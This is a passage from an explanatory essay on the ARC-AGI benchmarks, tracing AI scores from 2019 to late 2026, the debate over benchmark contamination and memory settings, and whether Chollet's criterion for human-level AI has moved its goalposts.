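Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. He now expected such abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". But he stood by his view of language models. He thought GPT-4 could only retrieve small programs it had absorbed from its training text, and that making it bigger would not have helped. He guessed that o3 put together a new program for each puzzle by searching through many possible chains of reasoning.

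That defense is reasonable, because he had said beforehand that the method would matter. But it is also convenient, because o3 was still built on a language model, and most people would have counted it as one when he made his forecast. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

In the same post Chollet denied that o3 was human-level AI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He said human-level AI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

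### The second set, and the problem of practice

Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30 percent on the next set even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95 percent. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grid puzzles, but they required longer chains of reasoning. An average puzzle took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first set. In May, Chollet and his colleagues reported that o3 scored 3 percent. The result was an imperfect test of his forecast because the version of o3 that OpenAI sold differed from the one ARC Prize had tested in December.

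The winner of that year's competition, which limited computing power, scored 24 percent at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial models improved faster. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the startup Poetiq had used GPT-5.2 to score 75 percent on the public puzzles, well above the human average, for under $8 a puzzle. In November 2026, ARC Prize reported a score of 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

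Practice may explain part of this. The foundation's own paper on its third set, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could prepare a model for the first two:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC style.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat until the practice puzzles cover almost every kind of rule.

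Chollet's team believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. They tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This shows that its training included ARC material, but it doesn't show that practice accounts for its score.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a more telling result from December 2026. A model with 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. GPT-3 had more than two thousand times as many adjustable numbers. Nobody would expect a model this small to hold a conversation, yet it scored far higher than o3 had in 2025. A model can evidently be good at these puzzles without much general ability, as Chollet had said of chess and Go. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*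 (2026) criticizes his definition on the same grounds, arguing that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a few possible actions, and must discover what they do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept most of the games private.

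The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a fairly good human player finished a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model earns about

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a small bonus for beating the person. Taking twice as many actions earns 25 percent, and ten times as many earns 1 percent. Later levels count for more. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions, so a model that barely finished every level would score roughly 4 percent. The best score at launch was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6, which means that the leading models finished very few levels.

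The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The designers kept the games that met this standard. OpenAI later estimated from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

Within six months, AI had largely solved the games too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with one setup and 62.7 percent with another. It needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of the levels. It took notes in its own shorthand on the rules of each game and the state of the board.

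| Benchmark | Launched | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3, 0% (2020) | o3 preview, 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3, 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% with OpenAI's settings, 70.3% on the standard setup (November 2026) |

### What the model is allowed to remember

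Astra's two scores differ by 30 points because of what the model can remember between moves. On each turn, a model receives the current picture, reasons about it and replies with a move. In the standard setup, it keeps its replies, including any notes it wrote in them, but loses the private reasoning behind them. A person in that position would have to work out the game again before every move from a few brief notes.

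OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 13.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI then switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One preserves the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarizes the early part of a long game, which the standard setup cut off. The score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to start its reasoning over with each move.

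ARC Prize had good reason for its caution, because a score achieved with custom software can reflect the programmers' skill as well as the model's. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build special software around a model for three of the public games, then tested that software on the rest. With one of these programs, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

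In his answer to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided the company reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize has since published scores both with such settings and on its standard setup. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100 percent with OpenAI's settings, and that users had complained about its failures. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than Astra on the standard setup, scoring 79 percent according to Mowshowitz in November and 81.2 percent according to Faisal in December.

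The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the score with memory is better for judging whether a machine can do what a person does, because the human players did not forget their plans after every move. The designers had defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on private games the system had never seen. On the 55 private games used for commercial models, that condition is met with OpenAI's settings and partly met without them. Another 55 games remain sealed for a competition among offline systems, where the winner scored 72.56 percent and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

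However, the scoring measures efficiency only in moves and ignores how much a model thinks between them. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or some $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $15 to $20 for each game they tried. ARC Prize's definition of human-level AI requires acquiring any skill a person can "as *efficiently* as a human can", and Astra was still far from meeting that standard on cost.

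### Whether the goalposts moved

Systems have succeeded on the puzzles three times, and each success was followed by a declaration that human-level AI had not arrived, so the charge of moving the goalposts is easy to make. The 2019 paper presented ARC as a measure of "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. By 2025, in a post quoted by Willison, Chollet was calling the first set of puzzles the most basic possible test of that ability. Passing it now showed only that a system had some fluid intelligence.

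The record mostly supports Chollet. In the June 2024 interview, before any model had done well, he stressed that even children could do the puzzles. Work on ARC-AGI-2 had started in 2022. He published his criterion in December 2024, before the second and third sets were public, and it requires people to keep devising new tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap between current AI and human-level AI "definitionally a moving target". Under such a rule, designers respond to each success with a new test until they can't find any more tasks that reveal the gap. ARC Prize's 2026 change to its reporting also favored the machines.

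Chollet also treated the successes as informative, as his reaction to o3 showed. ARC Prize (2025) put reasoning systems on a par with the invention of language models, though it still thought human-level AI needed new ideas. The ARC-AGI-3 paper accepts that agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. But it says that present models work well only where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" remain out of reach.

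The charge has more merit when applied to the words "easy for regular humans". People needed half a minute for a puzzle in the first set and five minutes in the second. In the third, a successful attempt at a whole game took a median of eight minutes, and a game could qualify even if eight of its ten testers failed. Ordinary people can still do each of these tasks, but "easy" has become a generous description. If the designers had kept to tasks that nearly everyone solves quickly, they might have run out of ones that AI couldn't solve sooner.

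Failure to find a suitable task might also mean only that the designers lacked imagination, so no one could be sure on any given day that the criterion had been met. Like the full Turing test, the criterion marks the arrival of human-level AI, so it gives no advance warning. Someone who wants a warning has to watch how long each set of puzzles lasts. The first lasted five years, the second nine months, if Poetiq's result on the public puzzles counts, and the third less than six months. One would expect lifetimes to shrink like this if tasks of this sort were running out, though companies also put far more effort into ARC once it was famous.

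As of December 2026, the criterion is not met. Early that year, for example, people were still better than AI models at recognizing a machine's voice in a conversation. Newer models may have caught up on that task, but the criterion requires that nobody can find another at which people do better. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the ARC result was impressive but disputed a claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the model was human-level AI. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world work, and thought the main unknown was how robust its new abilities were.

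ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize for ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Three other teams passed 85 percent. Systems of this kind no longer need a large company's computers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that ran a free model on four modest chips for twelve hours and scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard.

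According to Faisal, the foundation took the year's results as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. It compared the abilities used to prove the Riemann hypothesis to those its games require, such as planning and exploration. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to target what it calls the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas.

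That plan will test Chollet's criterion more severely than any score has, because having an original idea is hard for most people too. If ordinary testers can solve the new tasks without training, a low score for AI will show that the gap he described in 2024 is still there. But if only unusually inventive people can solve them, it will show that AI falls short of those people, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be fair.
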